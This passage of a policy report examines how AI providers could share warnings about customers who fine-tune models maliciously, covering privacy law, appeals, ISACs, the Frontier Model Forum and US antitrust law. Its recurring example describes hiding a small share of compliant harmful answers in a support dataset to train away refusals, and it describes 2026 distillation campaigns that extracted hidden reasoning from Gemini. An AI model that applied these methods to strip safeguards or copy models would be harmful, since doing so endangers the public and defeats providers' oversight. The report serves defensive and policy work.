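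If the Act applies to Norwell's training file, the file counts as content. The Act covers services that store or process data for the public, and fine-tuning plausibly fits that description. But part of the Act's protection applies only if the provider can access the data solely to store or process it. If A's terms also let it read files for safety checks, a court might decide that this protection doesn't cover the file. CNAS calls the Act's application to shared signals about distillation "unsettled".

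Two exceptions could help A if the Act does apply. One lets a provider disclose content when necessary to protect its own rights or property. This is harder to rely on once A has closed the account, because a warning mainly protects B. The other is the customer's consent, which A could seek in its terms of service before Norwell uploads anything. Consent is the more promising exception, provided that the terms describe the sharing clearly. CNAS proposes government guidance that would allow companies to share non-content signals, including account details and hashed prompts. The guidance would exclude personal information about legitimate users, but providers may not know who those users are until they have investigated.

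### Who could end up on the list by mistake

The best argument for sharing identities is that they still work when the attacker changes everything else. If Norwell's owner writes a new dataset in a private code, B's fingerprints and filters may miss it, but a verified identity would still match. Sharing also forces the owner to spend time and money on a new company and a new card, and each purchase is another chance to make a mistake.

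However, a wrong entry on a shared list does more damage than a wrong ban by one provider. An honest company banned by provider A can go to provider B, unless A has already warned B. If several providers rely on the same list, one reviewer's error can shut the company out of most commercial services. Providers that agree to refuse a customer together may also break antitrust law. The company could still fine-tune an open-weight model on its own hardware, which limits the harm from a mistake. But real attackers could do the same, so this option weakens the arguments for and against the list equally.

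Companies sometimes suspend accounts by mistake. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body certified under the EU's Digital Services Act, reviews decisions by social media platforms. More than three-quarters of the decisions in its first report went against the platform, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. The figure greatly overstates the general error rate, because people mainly appeal decisions they think are wrong, and the centre ruled for some users only because the platform hadn't sent it the content. Still, it suggests that a company's first decision isn't reliable enough to pass on without giving the customer a chance to challenge it.

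Safety researchers are at particular risk of being mistaken for attackers. Egler and colleagues created attack models through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to test their auditing agent. Someone measuring a provider's defences would upload harmful examples, see which ones the provider blocked, disguise them better and try again. Such repeated uploads are among the strongest evidence of malicious intent, so even a careful reviewer could conclude that a researcher was an attacker. The researcher's university card, network address and linked accounts could then bring colleagues under suspicion too.

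Providers can reduce this risk by letting researchers register a project in advance, with a named institution, a budget of training jobs and a promise not to release the models. The exchange could keep a list of approved projects for B to check before acting on A's warning. Registration isn't a complete defence, because an attacker could pose as a researcher and an independent researcher may have no institution to vouch for them. A should therefore also ask anyone who could plausibly be testing its service for an explanation before naming them.

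### Notice, appeal, correction and expiry

A should tell Norwell that it has shared Norwell's details, what kind of abuse it reported, who received the report and how to challenge it. Otherwise, an honest customer wouldn't know there was anything to appeal. The notice doesn't have to reveal which examples A caught or how. If the police ask for a delay, A can postpone the notice but should set a fixed date for sending it.

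A should hear the appeal first, because it has the evidence, and should assign it to someone who didn't make the original decision. An honest customer might show the invoice for a dataset bought from a supplier, or show that someone had stolen the account's access key. Lantern's members must also give users a way to appeal. If A and the customer still disagree, an independent reviewer could examine the file under a duty of confidentiality. Appeals Centre Europe handles disputes about platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, so fine-tuning providers would have to fund their own reviewer. B should also hear from the customer before refusing service, because B may know something that A doesn't.

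A correction has to reach every provider that relied on the entry. Only the company that uploaded a Lantern signal can remove it. In 2025, members removed 44,210 signals, including 453 pieces of account information, because they no longer met Lantern's purpose or had reached their time limit. Removal alone won't help a customer whom B has already rejected. Private matching makes it harder to tell other providers about a correction, because A doesn't know which of them found a match. B could solve this by repeating the match every week and reopening any decision that depended on an entry that has since disappeared.

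Expiry limits the harm from mistakes that nobody appeals. Suppose the exchange adds 100 customers a year and five of them are innocent. After ten years without expiry, the list contains 50 innocent customers. If entries last two years, it never contains more than ten innocent customers. The right period depends on the identifier. An entry for a network address should expire within days and one for a phone number within months, before someone else receives the address or number. An entry for a verified identity could reasonably last a year or two. Before renewing any entry, A should have to review the evidence again, and if it has already deleted Norwell's file, it should let Norwell's entry expire.

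## Information sharing centres and the Frontier Model Forum

Provider A could phone provider B about the Norwell case, but only if it knows the right person there, and providers that nobody thinks to call would not hear about it. Other industries exchange warnings through permanent bodies called Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs). The US government has proposed one for AI, and six large AI companies already share some warnings through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit.

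### How an ISAC works

An ISAC is a membership organisation, usually for one industry, such as finance, water or healthcare. Companies typically pay a fee, sign a confidentiality agreement and name the employees who may receive warnings. The centre's analysts collect reports from members and the government, check them, and send out the ones that matter. Members also meet, and at IT-ISAC, the centre for information technology companies, they discuss AI threats in the technical committee and special interest groups, according to IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*.

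If fine-tuning providers had an ISAC, A would send it the record on Norwell. An analyst would ask A about anything unclear and compare the record with earlier reports. If another provider had reported the same harmful examples a month before, the analyst could tell every member that one attacker was probably trying several providers, which neither company could have known from its own files. Ten providers would also need only ten agreements with a centre, rather than 45 with one another.

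Companies are often reluctant to admit that an attacker got past them, so ISACs commonly let members submit reports anonymously, with only the centre knowing who sent them. This works well in an industry with thousands of similar companies, but among fine-tuning providers the details of a report would often identify the sender. A warning about a tuned Gemini model would almost certainly come from Google, and one about Claude 3 Haiku from Amazon. The sender could leave out the base model, but other providers would then not know whether they host the same one.

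Anonymity also makes it harder for B to judge whether two warnings are independent evidence or the same mistake repeated. The analyst could solve this by stating on the record how many members found the abuse before hearing about it from anyone else.

### Who may see a warning

Most ISACs label their warnings with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), the colour scheme in A's sample record. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the current version, which has five labels.

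| Label | Who may see the information | What A might send under it |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | Norwell's name, told to one investigator at B |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Hashes of the 100 harmful examples |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need to know | Advice for companies that resell B's service |
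| TLP:GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public | A general description of the method |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A published report |

A's sample record used TLP:AMBER with a note excluding clients. TLP:AMBER+STRICT would have excluded them without the note. By contrast, the NSA, CISA and the FBI marked their September 2026 advisory on distillation TLP:CLEAR, so recipients can share it with anyone.

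The labels aren't legally binding. A member that ignores one might lose its access to the ISAC, but by then the information has been disclosed. The labels also limit only who may see a warning, not what a recipient may do with it. If provider A sent provider B the names of 20 suspended customers, B's sales team could contact them without breaking TLP:AMBER+STRICT, as long as someone at B had decided that the team needed to know. An exchange between competitors therefore needs separate rules on how recipients may use the information.

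### Free-riding, and whether ISACs work

Sending a warning takes time and mainly helps other companies. Suppose a reviewed warning costs a provider $5,000 in staff time and saves nine other providers $2,000 each, or $18,000 in total, but saves the sender nothing. If all ten providers send one warning a year, each gains a net $13,000. A provider that free-rides, receiving the others' warnings without sending its own, gains $18,000. Each provider therefore has a reason to stop sending, but if they all stop, nobody gains anything.

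An ISAC can respond by requiring a minimum number of contributions or by giving more to the members that contribute most. Quotas would be risky for fine-tuning because malicious jobs are probably rare. A provider with no real cases would be tempted to fill its quota with automatic flags, nearly all of them about innocent customers.

Expelling members that only receive warnings would also be a mistake. A small provider may have nothing to report and still be the next place Norwell tries, and the only downside for other members of warning it is a slightly higher risk of a leak. It would be better to ask such members whether each warning matched anything and whether the match was correct. GIFCT, which shares hashes of terrorist content, gets very little of this feedback from its members.

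It is hard to tell how much ISACs improve their members' security. IT-ISAC argues that they have proven their worth, since people once viewed them as ineffective but now instinctively propose a new one whenever they see a gap in information sharing. This shows that the model has become popular, but IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in the question and gives no figures for attacks prevented.

Comparing members with non-members wouldn't show whether the warnings help. Companies with good security teams are probably more likely to join, so members might suffer fewer break-ins even if the warnings were useless. Warnings also help members notice attacks they would otherwise have missed, which makes members look worse in the comparison. The number of signals shared isn't a good measure either. Lantern's members shared three times as many in 2025 as in 2024 but reported acting on far fewer accounts.

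A fine-tuning exchange could collect a more useful number from the start by counting how often a warning led a provider to a malicious file that the provider's own checks had missed. If shared warnings matched 40 malicious uploads in a year and the recipients' own checks also caught 30 of them, sharing led to ten additional detections.

### The proposed AI-ISAC

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called for an AI-ISAC and assigned the job jointly to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Department of Homeland Security, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an infrastructure sector. It would probably help AI companies share information about threats, including vulnerabilities in AI models, and brief the government on what they found. It could plausibly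 handle malicious fine-tuning too.

In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, told reporters that the government was still reviewing a "pre-decisional memo" with several options for an AI information-sharing centre. He knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Andersen said the government didn't want to duplicate what private companies might already have. He also wanted to get the design right so that the industry wouldn't feel it had to build a parallel group later. There was no sign of a launch by early December 2026.

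In July the White House announced a group through which AI developers and providers of essential services share information about software vulnerabilities that advanced AI systems find. It includes developers of open-source models, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), although officials didn't say which ones. In November a White House AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks (EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026)). CISA, which already has a voluntary process for sharing AI security information, was missing from public discussions of the task force. Experts told Geller (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026) that without CISA the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators.

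These groups exist mainly to protect organisations from attackers who use AI. If Norwell's tuned model wrote malware, a bank would want to know about the malware but would have no use for hashes of Norwell's training examples. B could use the hashes but might not belong to the group.

IT-ISAC argues that the government doesn't need a new centre, because AI is one of many tools attackers use and there are no separate ISACs for phishing or custom malware. The existing centres look at all of an attacker's methods together, know their own industries, and exchange information through a national council. They also have trusted channels to and from the government, which could use them today to share its intelligence on AI threats.

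This argument is good for attackers who use AI to break into companies, but weaker for malicious fine-tuning, where the attacker is a paying customer and the evidence consists of training files and tuned models. Few of IT-ISAC's members could use that evidence. But the centre could set up a special interest group for the companies that sell fine-tuning, which would give them analysts, confidentiality rules and a legal structure much sooner than a new body could.

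### What the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to share

The FMF has the most relevant channel already in use. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and all six signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share safety information with one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information:

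- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws in frontier models (the most advanced ones), such as jailbreaks, data poisoning and other attempts to bypass safeguards.
- Threats involving unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulation of them, such as threat actors, attack methods and indicators.
- Capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks.

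Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses. The table shows how each applies to a warning about Norwell.

| Permitted use | What B could do with A's warning |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Search new uploads for A's hashes |
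| Safe development of models | Write new examples that train its models to keep refusing |
| Incident response | Plan how to withdraw a maliciously tuned model |
| Model evaluations | Add similar dangerous requests to its tests of tuned models |
| Safeguards | Reduce the influence of harmful examples during training |
| Safety research | Study why a 10% mixture weakens refusals |
| Safety guidance | Rewrite its instructions for reviewers |
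| Monitoring and detection | Look for misuse of models it has already tuned |
| Vulnerability assessments | Submit a similar file to its own service |

These rules limit how a recipient may use shared information, which the Traffic Light Protocol can't do. B's sales team couldn't contact A's suspended customers, because selling isn't a listed use. B may use the warning to profile a threat actor and detect misuse. Closing an account seems a natural next step, but the forum's public description doesn't list that or refusing a customer as a permitted use. B would need to check the agreement itself before rejecting Norwell based on A's warning.

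The Frontier Model Forum has described its results in positive but general terms. In February 2026 it reported that members had successfully shared information in the agreed categories and that this had supported their efforts to improve safety. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts in biology and computer security, which can serve harmless or harmful purposes. In May it made a slightly stronger claim, that shared information had led to concrete improvements across member companies.

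Neither update contains a number or describes a case. The forum doesn't say how many warnings members sent, how many of the six sent any, or what a recipient changed in response. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a fixed weakness could help attackers find a similar one. But Lantern also handles sensitive material, and it publishes how many signals its members share and how many accounts they act on. The forum's updates are good evidence that the channel works and that companies use it, but they provide little evidence of how much safer it has made anyone.

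### Applying the agreement to malicious fine-tuning

The method Norwell used fits the first category well, because training a model to comply with dangerous requests is an attempt to bypass its safeguards. The forum doesn't name fine-tuning as an example, however. The word "fine-tuning" appears only once in the May brief, in the list of permitted uses, as a way to repair safety gaps.

Information about Norwell itself is harder to classify. The second category includes threat actors and indicators, but it concerns unauthorised access or manipulation, and Norwell paid for its access and used the service as designed. A could argue, probably correctly, that training away a model's refusals is manipulation, but a cautious lawyer might advise A to share the method and withhold Norwell's name.

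It is also unclear whether the agreement covers a method tested on GPT-4o or Claude 3 Haiku, because it is about risks unique to frontier AI and providers mostly offer tuning on older models. A can best argue that the same training could weaken a newer model once a provider opens it for tuning.

Whether A can share the harmful examples may depend most on their subject. The Frontier Model Forum describes the sharing as narrowly scoped and meant for major risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats. A can share Norwell's 100 examples with some confidence if they concern nerve agents, but they may fall outside that scope if they teach a model to write convincing messages from a fake bank. The word "including" leaves room for other subjects, but one customer's fraud scheme is hard to describe as a risk to national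 security.

A could get round this by sharing only the method. Hiding a small share of compliant answers in an ordinary support dataset works the same way whether the subject is poison or fraud. A could describe the mixture and the checks it got past without mentioning banks. B would learn how to look for the next attempt, but couldn't recognise Norwell's own examples.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that the narrow scope brings together the teams working on each problem and spares them from low-value warnings. Fraud is much more common than weapons development, so an agreement that covered every kind of misuse might bury the rare warning about nerve agents among reports of fraud. The forum could avoid this with a separate feed for malicious fine-tuning, which only the members that sell or test tuned models would need to read.

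A bigger weakness is that the forum doesn't include every company that sells fine-tuning. Among its members, Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell it, though OpenAI is closing its service. Thinking Machines, which sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker, isn't a member. A customer rejected by the big companies might well go there next, and no member could warn Thinking Machines through the forum.

A warning about a rejected customer helps only if the company that sends it and the company that needs it both belong to the exchange, so the benefit grows faster than the membership. Suppose that eight companies sell fine-tuning and three of them belong. If a rejected customer is equally likely to start at any of the eight and then move to any other, the chance that both companies are members is 3/8 × 2/7, or about 11%. With four members it is 21%, and with six it is 54%. The real figure for the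 forum could be higher because its members are large and attract more customers.

In February the forum planned to expand by trying voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and in May it was still working on this. A company that mainly hosts other developers' open-weight models might not qualify as a frontier AI company, so the first round of expansion could leave out the hosts that matter most for fine-tuning.

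### The distillation campaigns of 2026

The forum's channel has had one public test against a real group of attackers. In early 2026, three forum members disclosed attempts at adversarial distillation, the unauthorised copying of a model through its outputs.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini, which normally shows users only a summary of its reasoning. The attackers tried to obtain the full reasoning by instructing Gemini to keep it in the same language as the user's question. The prompts covered such a wide range of tasks that Google suspected an attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google's systems recognised the attack as it happened and protected the reasoning. Google attributed such attempts in general to businesses and researchers around the world, and had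 seen no direct attacks on its models from the government-backed hacking groups it tracks.

OpenAI told a House committee on China that people connected with the Chinese company DeepSeek had bypassed its access restrictions and collected outputs to train their own models, according to Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026). Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fake accounts. The average of roughly 670 exchanges per account wouldn't look strange for a busy business customer, and the campaigns became obvious only when Anthropic looked at many accounts together.

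A single company can do this for its own accounts, but it can't see the same attacker's accounts at other companies. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the forum to detect distillation. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter and called the collaboration rare.

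The forum's director, Chris Meserole, gave a more limited account to a House subcommittee on 4 June (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). He said that antitrust concerns had forced the forum to be fairly conservative even in discussing how to identify distillation, and added, "We have not had a conversation about how to counter it."

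The two accounts are compatible, since Bloomberg also described sharing for detection. Members could tell one another what distillation looks like, and each could then respond alone. Google, for example, disables attackers' accounts and has defences that can make its outputs less useful for training. The members hadn't discussed a joint response, at least through the forum, such as blocking the same accounts at the same time. The lack of one helps attackers who switch providers after every block.

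Doubts about antitrust law explain at least part of the hesitation. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed bill to reduce them. In written evidence for the same hearing, Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share and said that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

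Sharing hadn't ended distillation by the autumn. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) had been extracting outputs from American models since at least late 2024. The targets included Grok, whose developer, xAI, isn't a member of the forum. Developers may also have nothing to share about some distillation. Martindale (2026) pointed out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that buying other people's recorded conversations with a model is harder to stop than direct attacks.

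In October, members of Congress from both parties proposed a bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidance on distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). None of this shows that the forum's sharing failed, because the campaigns might have been larger without it. The companies haven't published figures that would allow a comparison.

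### What carries over to fine-tuning

AI companies' response to distillation has shown that fierce competitors will share warnings about customers' behaviour when they have a strong enough reason. The Frontier Model Forum now has confidentiality rules, a secure channel and working contacts between security teams, and members could use all three to share warnings about malicious fine-tuning. They also have practice with a threat that looks like ordinary use. The forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) notes that distillation is difficult to detect because each common method also has harmless uses. Reviewers of training files have the same difficulty with data for toxicology courses and safety research, which can look malicious.

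The two threats differ in ways that affect what an exchange has to do.

| | Adversarial distillation | Malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses most | The developer whose model someone copies | Mostly outsiders, such as victims of fraud |
| Known attackers | Six companies named by US agencies | None named publicly |
| Main evidence | Patterns across many accounts and requests | One training file and the model it produces |
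| Time to act | Throughout a long campaign | Ideally before the provider releases the model |
| Who needs the warning | Developers of leading models | Every company that sells fine-tuning |

Some of these differences make sharing work better against malicious fine-tuning than against distillation. A distiller's individual requests may look innocent, so members have to exchange information about large patterns of use. In the Norwell case, most of the evidence is in one file, and A can send 100 hashes without revealing anything about its other customers. B can also stop the abuse completely by rejecting a single job, but a blocked distiller keeps the answers it has already collected.

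Speed matters more for malicious fine-tuning than for distillation, however. Distillers have run campaigns since late 2024, so a warning that takes a month may still be useful. But Norwell could apply to B a week after A rejects it and have a tuned model within hours. Occasional meetings would be far too slow. The exchange would need an automatic feed for hashes and method descriptions, and an analyst who could send a reviewed warning within a day or two.

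Members also have less incentive to share intelligence about malicious fine-tuning than about distillation, which threatens their own business. Meserole told the subcommittee that American models' lead over foreign ones had shrunk from perhaps 12 to 18 months to between four and six, and thought distillation was part of the reason. If provider B tunes a model for a fraudster because provider A stayed silent, the fraudster's victims bear the losses, and A may never hear about them. Members might therefore put less work into warnings about fine-tuning unless regulators, customers or the forum expected it of them.

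Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that measures against distillation should also help against other threats, and gave threat-intelligence sharing as an example. On that view, the companies should build their distillation channel so that it can also carry warnings about malicious fine-tuning, since this would take little extra effort. Meserole likewise told Congress that strengthening existing channels would be faster and more effective than building new institutions.

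The forum could start by stating in writing that deliberately training away a model's refusals counts as an attempt to bypass safeguards, whatever the subject of the harmful examples and however old the model. It could then let companies that sell fine-tuning join solely to share information about such attempts, without access to the six members' more sensitive information about dangerous capabilities, such as biological weapons. Thinking Machines, for example, could then receive A's hashes and send back its own warnings.

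## Antitrust law and legal protection for sharing

Provider A and provider B compete for the same customers, so antitrust law applies to anything they do together about Norwell. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bars agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A court could object to a warning about Norwell if sharing the information weakened competition between the providers, or if they had agreed to refuse Norwell as a customer. Sharing the information carries little legal risk if the exchange is well run, but an agreement to refuse a customer could get every member sued.

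A company that proves an antitrust violation can recover three times its losses and collect the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. Suppose an unlawful joint ban cost an honest customer $400,000 in profit. Any company that took part in the ban could then owe $1.2 million, plus the customer's legal fees. A 1% chance of owing $1.2 million has an expected cost of $12,000, more than twice the $5,000 in staff time assumed earlier for a reviewed warning. Because the warning mainly protects other companies, A's lawyers have little reason to accept even a small risk.

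### Warning a competitor or agreeing with one

Courts judge most exchanges of information under the "rule of reason", which means they examine the market and weigh any harm the exchange did to competition against any benefit. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court noted that exchanging information can make a market more competitive. Exchanges are dangerous when they cover prices, costs, output or future plans, especially when there are few sellers, because companies can use such information to stop competing. Hashes of Norwell's 100 harmful examples reveal none of this. B doesn't need a note on Norwell's monthly spending, which would reveal some of it.

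An agreement among competitors to refuse a customer is a group boycott, and good motives are a poor defence. In the 1930s, a guild of American dress manufacturers agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of its members' designs. The guild argued that it was protecting its members from theft. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court held that this wouldn't excuse the boycott even if state law treated the copying as a wrong. A court could reject a similar defence from AI providers that jointly punished malicious customers.

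But not all joint refusals are automatically illegal. *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) concerned a buying cooperative that had expelled a member, and the Court reserved automatic condemnation mainly for groups that have market power or control something a competitor needs. A joint ban on Norwell would probably get the fuller analysis, because its aim isn't to hurt a rival provider. The ban would look much worse if the customer were a start-up whose AI products competed with A's.

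Provider A can email provider B that it closed Norwell's account because a reviewer found 100 training examples that teach a model to give dangerous help, attach the evidence, and let B decide what to do about Norwell. If A adds that it will refuse anyone B bans as long as B does the same, it has proposed a boycott.

Courts can also infer an agreement from similar conduct if there is other evidence of a common plan. Similar conduct alone isn't enough, as the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). If six providers all rejected the same customer within an hour of a warning, and none had opened the customer's file, a plaintiff would have good initial evidence of an agreement. A provider that investigates and records its own reasons is much harder to accuse of joining one.

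| What A and B do | Likely legal treatment |
|---|---|
| A sends hashes and a description of the method | Rule of reason, with little risk |
| A explains why it closed Norwell's account, and B investigates and decides | Rule of reason, with fairly little risk |
| B's software rejects everyone on A's list | No explicit agreement, but a court might infer one |
| A and B agree to refuse anyone the other has banned | Group boycott, with high risk |
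| A and B agree what to charge customers with risky data | Price-fixing, which is automatically illegal |

### What cement makers and lenders were allowed to share

The most useful precedent is a century old and involves American cement makers. They used to promise a builder enough cement for one job at a fixed price, and the builder paid only for what it took. Some builders signed such contracts with several makers for the same job. If the price rose, they took far more cement than the job needed and used the rest elsewhere. In response, the makers' trade association collected details of the contracts and checked how much cement each job required, so that a maker could refuse to deliver the excess. It also circulated lists of customers who were behind on their payments.

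The government sued, and in *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925) the Supreme Court ruled for the cement makers. It held that sharing information to prevent fraud by customers wasn't an unlawful restraint of trade. The Court stressed that the government hadn't proved any agreement about how the makers would use the lists of late payers. Each maker could still give credit to anyone it liked.

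Norwell resembles the dishonest builders because it bought a service for a false purpose and could try the same trick on several sellers. A's warning would serve the same function as the association's records. The analogy is imperfect because the cement makers were protecting themselves from losses, while malicious fine-tuning mostly hurts outsiders.

Later courts applied the same distinction to credit. In *Burtch v. Milberg Factors* (2011), the trustee of a bankrupt discount clothing chain sued finance companies that had shared information about the chain's creditworthiness and then cut its credit. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal because the trustee had not plausibly alleged that the companies agreed on how to act on that information. The companies had also acted differently from one another, which made an agreement less likely. The result was similar in *Michelman v. Clark-Schwebel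 Fiber Glass* (1976), which involved suppliers who had discussed a struggling customer.

In *Catalano v. Target Sales* (1980), by contrast, beer wholesalers had agreed to stop giving shops short-term credit. The Supreme Court treated the agreement as price-fixing, which is automatically illegal. So wholesalers may warn one another that a shop doesn't pay its bills, and each may then decide on its own to demand cash, but they may not agree to do so.

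These cases are good authority for sharing warnings about Norwell, but none involved a market quite like this one. Few companies sell fine-tuning of leading models, so a customer refused by several of them has fewer alternatives than a builder looking for cement. A court might therefore examine the effects of a shared list more closely.

A would also be unwise to rest its defence on public safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to weigh that argument, because the rule of reason is about effects on competition. A would do better to argue that its warnings don't affect competition, because B still sets its own prices, makes its own decisions, and can take Norwell's business if it disagrees with A.

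### What the enforcement agencies have said

Security teams once had the same legal worries about sharing information on ordinary cyberattacks. Schnabel and Crane recount that in 2014 the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found companies hesitating to share threat information because lawyers had warned them about antitrust. The agencies responded with a joint statement that antitrust shouldn't be a roadblock to legitimate sharing. They reasoned that this information is usually technical, like a malicious file's signature, and very different from prices or business plans.

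In October 2014 the DOJ applied this reasoning to TruSTAR, a platform that the security company CyberPoint wanted to run so that companies could anonymously share details of attacks and ways to stop them. CyberPoint asked for a business review letter, in which the DOJ tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, and the DOJ replied that it didn't. The letter is a helpful model for anyone who wants to run an exchange on malicious fine-tuning, because hashes and descriptions of methods are also technical. It is less helpful for sharing the names of banned customers, since TruSTAR was for describing attacks, not naming clients.

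Schnabel and Crane argue that business review letters take months, which is too slow when researchers need to collaborate urgently. This is a good objection to requesting a letter for each new problem. But an exchange could request a single letter about its standing rules and then send thousands of warnings under them, as CyberPoint proposed to do. A wait of several months would then be tolerable.

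A favourable letter or statement describes only the federal agencies' intentions. State attorneys general and customers can still bring their own antitrust cases, and the agencies can change their minds. In late 2024 the agencies withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which had given companies some reassurance. They have since asked for comments on a replacement, and RAND, the Mercatus Center and others urged them to cover AI security. They hadn't issued any such guidance when Schnabel and Crane wrote. A senior American official quoted in Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* wanted to hear more about possible collaborations on AI safety before deciding whether they were a problem.

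### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

In December 2015, Congress went further than the agencies by passing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with one another and with the government for cybersecurity purposes. Sharing that follows the Act's rules doesn't violate antitrust law or expose the company to other lawsuits over the sharing. The Act permits this sharing even where other laws would forbid it, which would include the privacy statutes that complicate sharing customers' files. If A's warning fits the Act, A avoids most of the legal problems with sharing it in the United States.

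Whether information about malicious fine-tuning counts as a threat indicator depends on two definitions. A threat indicator is information necessary to describe or identify such things as a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, or another attribute of a cybersecurity threat. A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information on it.

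The Act fits best if Norwell's examples teach a model to break into computers, because Norwell would then be using A's system to prepare attacks on other systems, which is close to the definition. If the examples teach a model to make nerve agents, the danger is far greater, but the Act fits less well because the intended victims are people and no computer is under attack. A could argue that the model's refusals are a security control and that Norwell defeated them, but the Act is about controls that protect information systems, and refusals protect the public from what the system produces. Norwell was also an authorised customer using a feature A sells, which further weakens the argument.

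| What A shares | If the examples teach hacking | If they teach nerve agents |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the method | Probably covered | Doubtful |
| The 100 harmful examples | Probably covered, if B needs them to identify the threat | Doubtful |
| The 900 support conversations | Mostly not, because they aren't necessary | Not covered |
| Norwell's account details | Arguable, as an attribute of the threat | Doubtful |

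Two exclusions in the Act further weaken A's position. First, an action that only violates consumer terms of service isn't a cybersecurity threat. This exclusion may not apply to Norwell, which is a business, but it might cover a person fine-tuning a model at home. Second, the Act doesn't permit boycotts or exchanges of customer lists. A monthly file of 500 banned customers might count as a customer list, though a single banned account probably wouldn't.

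Before sharing, A must check the indicator for personal information that isn't directly related to the threat and remove what it finds, or use software that does so. For example, it would have to remove the names in the support conversations. The duty covers only information that A knows is personal when it shares it, so an honest mistake wouldn't break the rule. It is harder to decide whether to remove the name of Norwell's owner, which relates directly to the threat if the owner planned the attack, but not if the owner bought the examples without reading them.

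Experts disagree about how far the Act reaches. Schnabel and Crane write that it doesn't cover the current risks from AI. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share intelligence. In *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026), he says he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI needs, though he would like Congress to add terms such as distillation attacks. Both views fit the table because they concern different kinds of AI threat.

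### An expiry date of 11 December

The Act's protections may soon end. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods, letting it lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The latest extension, part of a temporary funding bill in September, runs until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). There was no sign of a renewal by early December.

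Nearly everyone in the dispute supports the Act itself. In *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026), Starks describes a letter of 1 November in which 35 business groups asked Congress to renew the Act for ten years through the annual defence bill. The House version of the bill includes a ten-year renewal, but the Senate version doesn't. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, will support a long extension only if Congress also restricts how officials can press social media companies to remove posts. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, blames Paul for the impasse, and their talks have made no progress.

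If the Act lapses again, sharing won't become illegal, but A and B would be subject to ordinary antitrust law, as applied in the cement and credit cases, without a statute to end a lawsuit early. The Act would still protect sharing that took place before it expired. Peters has introduced a bill that would protect companies retroactively for an earlier gap, but A couldn't safely send a warning during a new gap on the assumption that Congress would later protect it.

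The lapses are a rough test of how much legal protection matters. Daniel has seen little change in how much information companies share, but he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. This is one person's impression, and he leads a group whose members had already built their channels. It is plausible, though, because companies that already have staff, software and habits for sharing are unlikely to stop over a short gap in the law. An exchange for intelligence about malicious fine-tuning doesn't exist yet, so uncertainty could hold it back.

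### The AI security bill of July 2026

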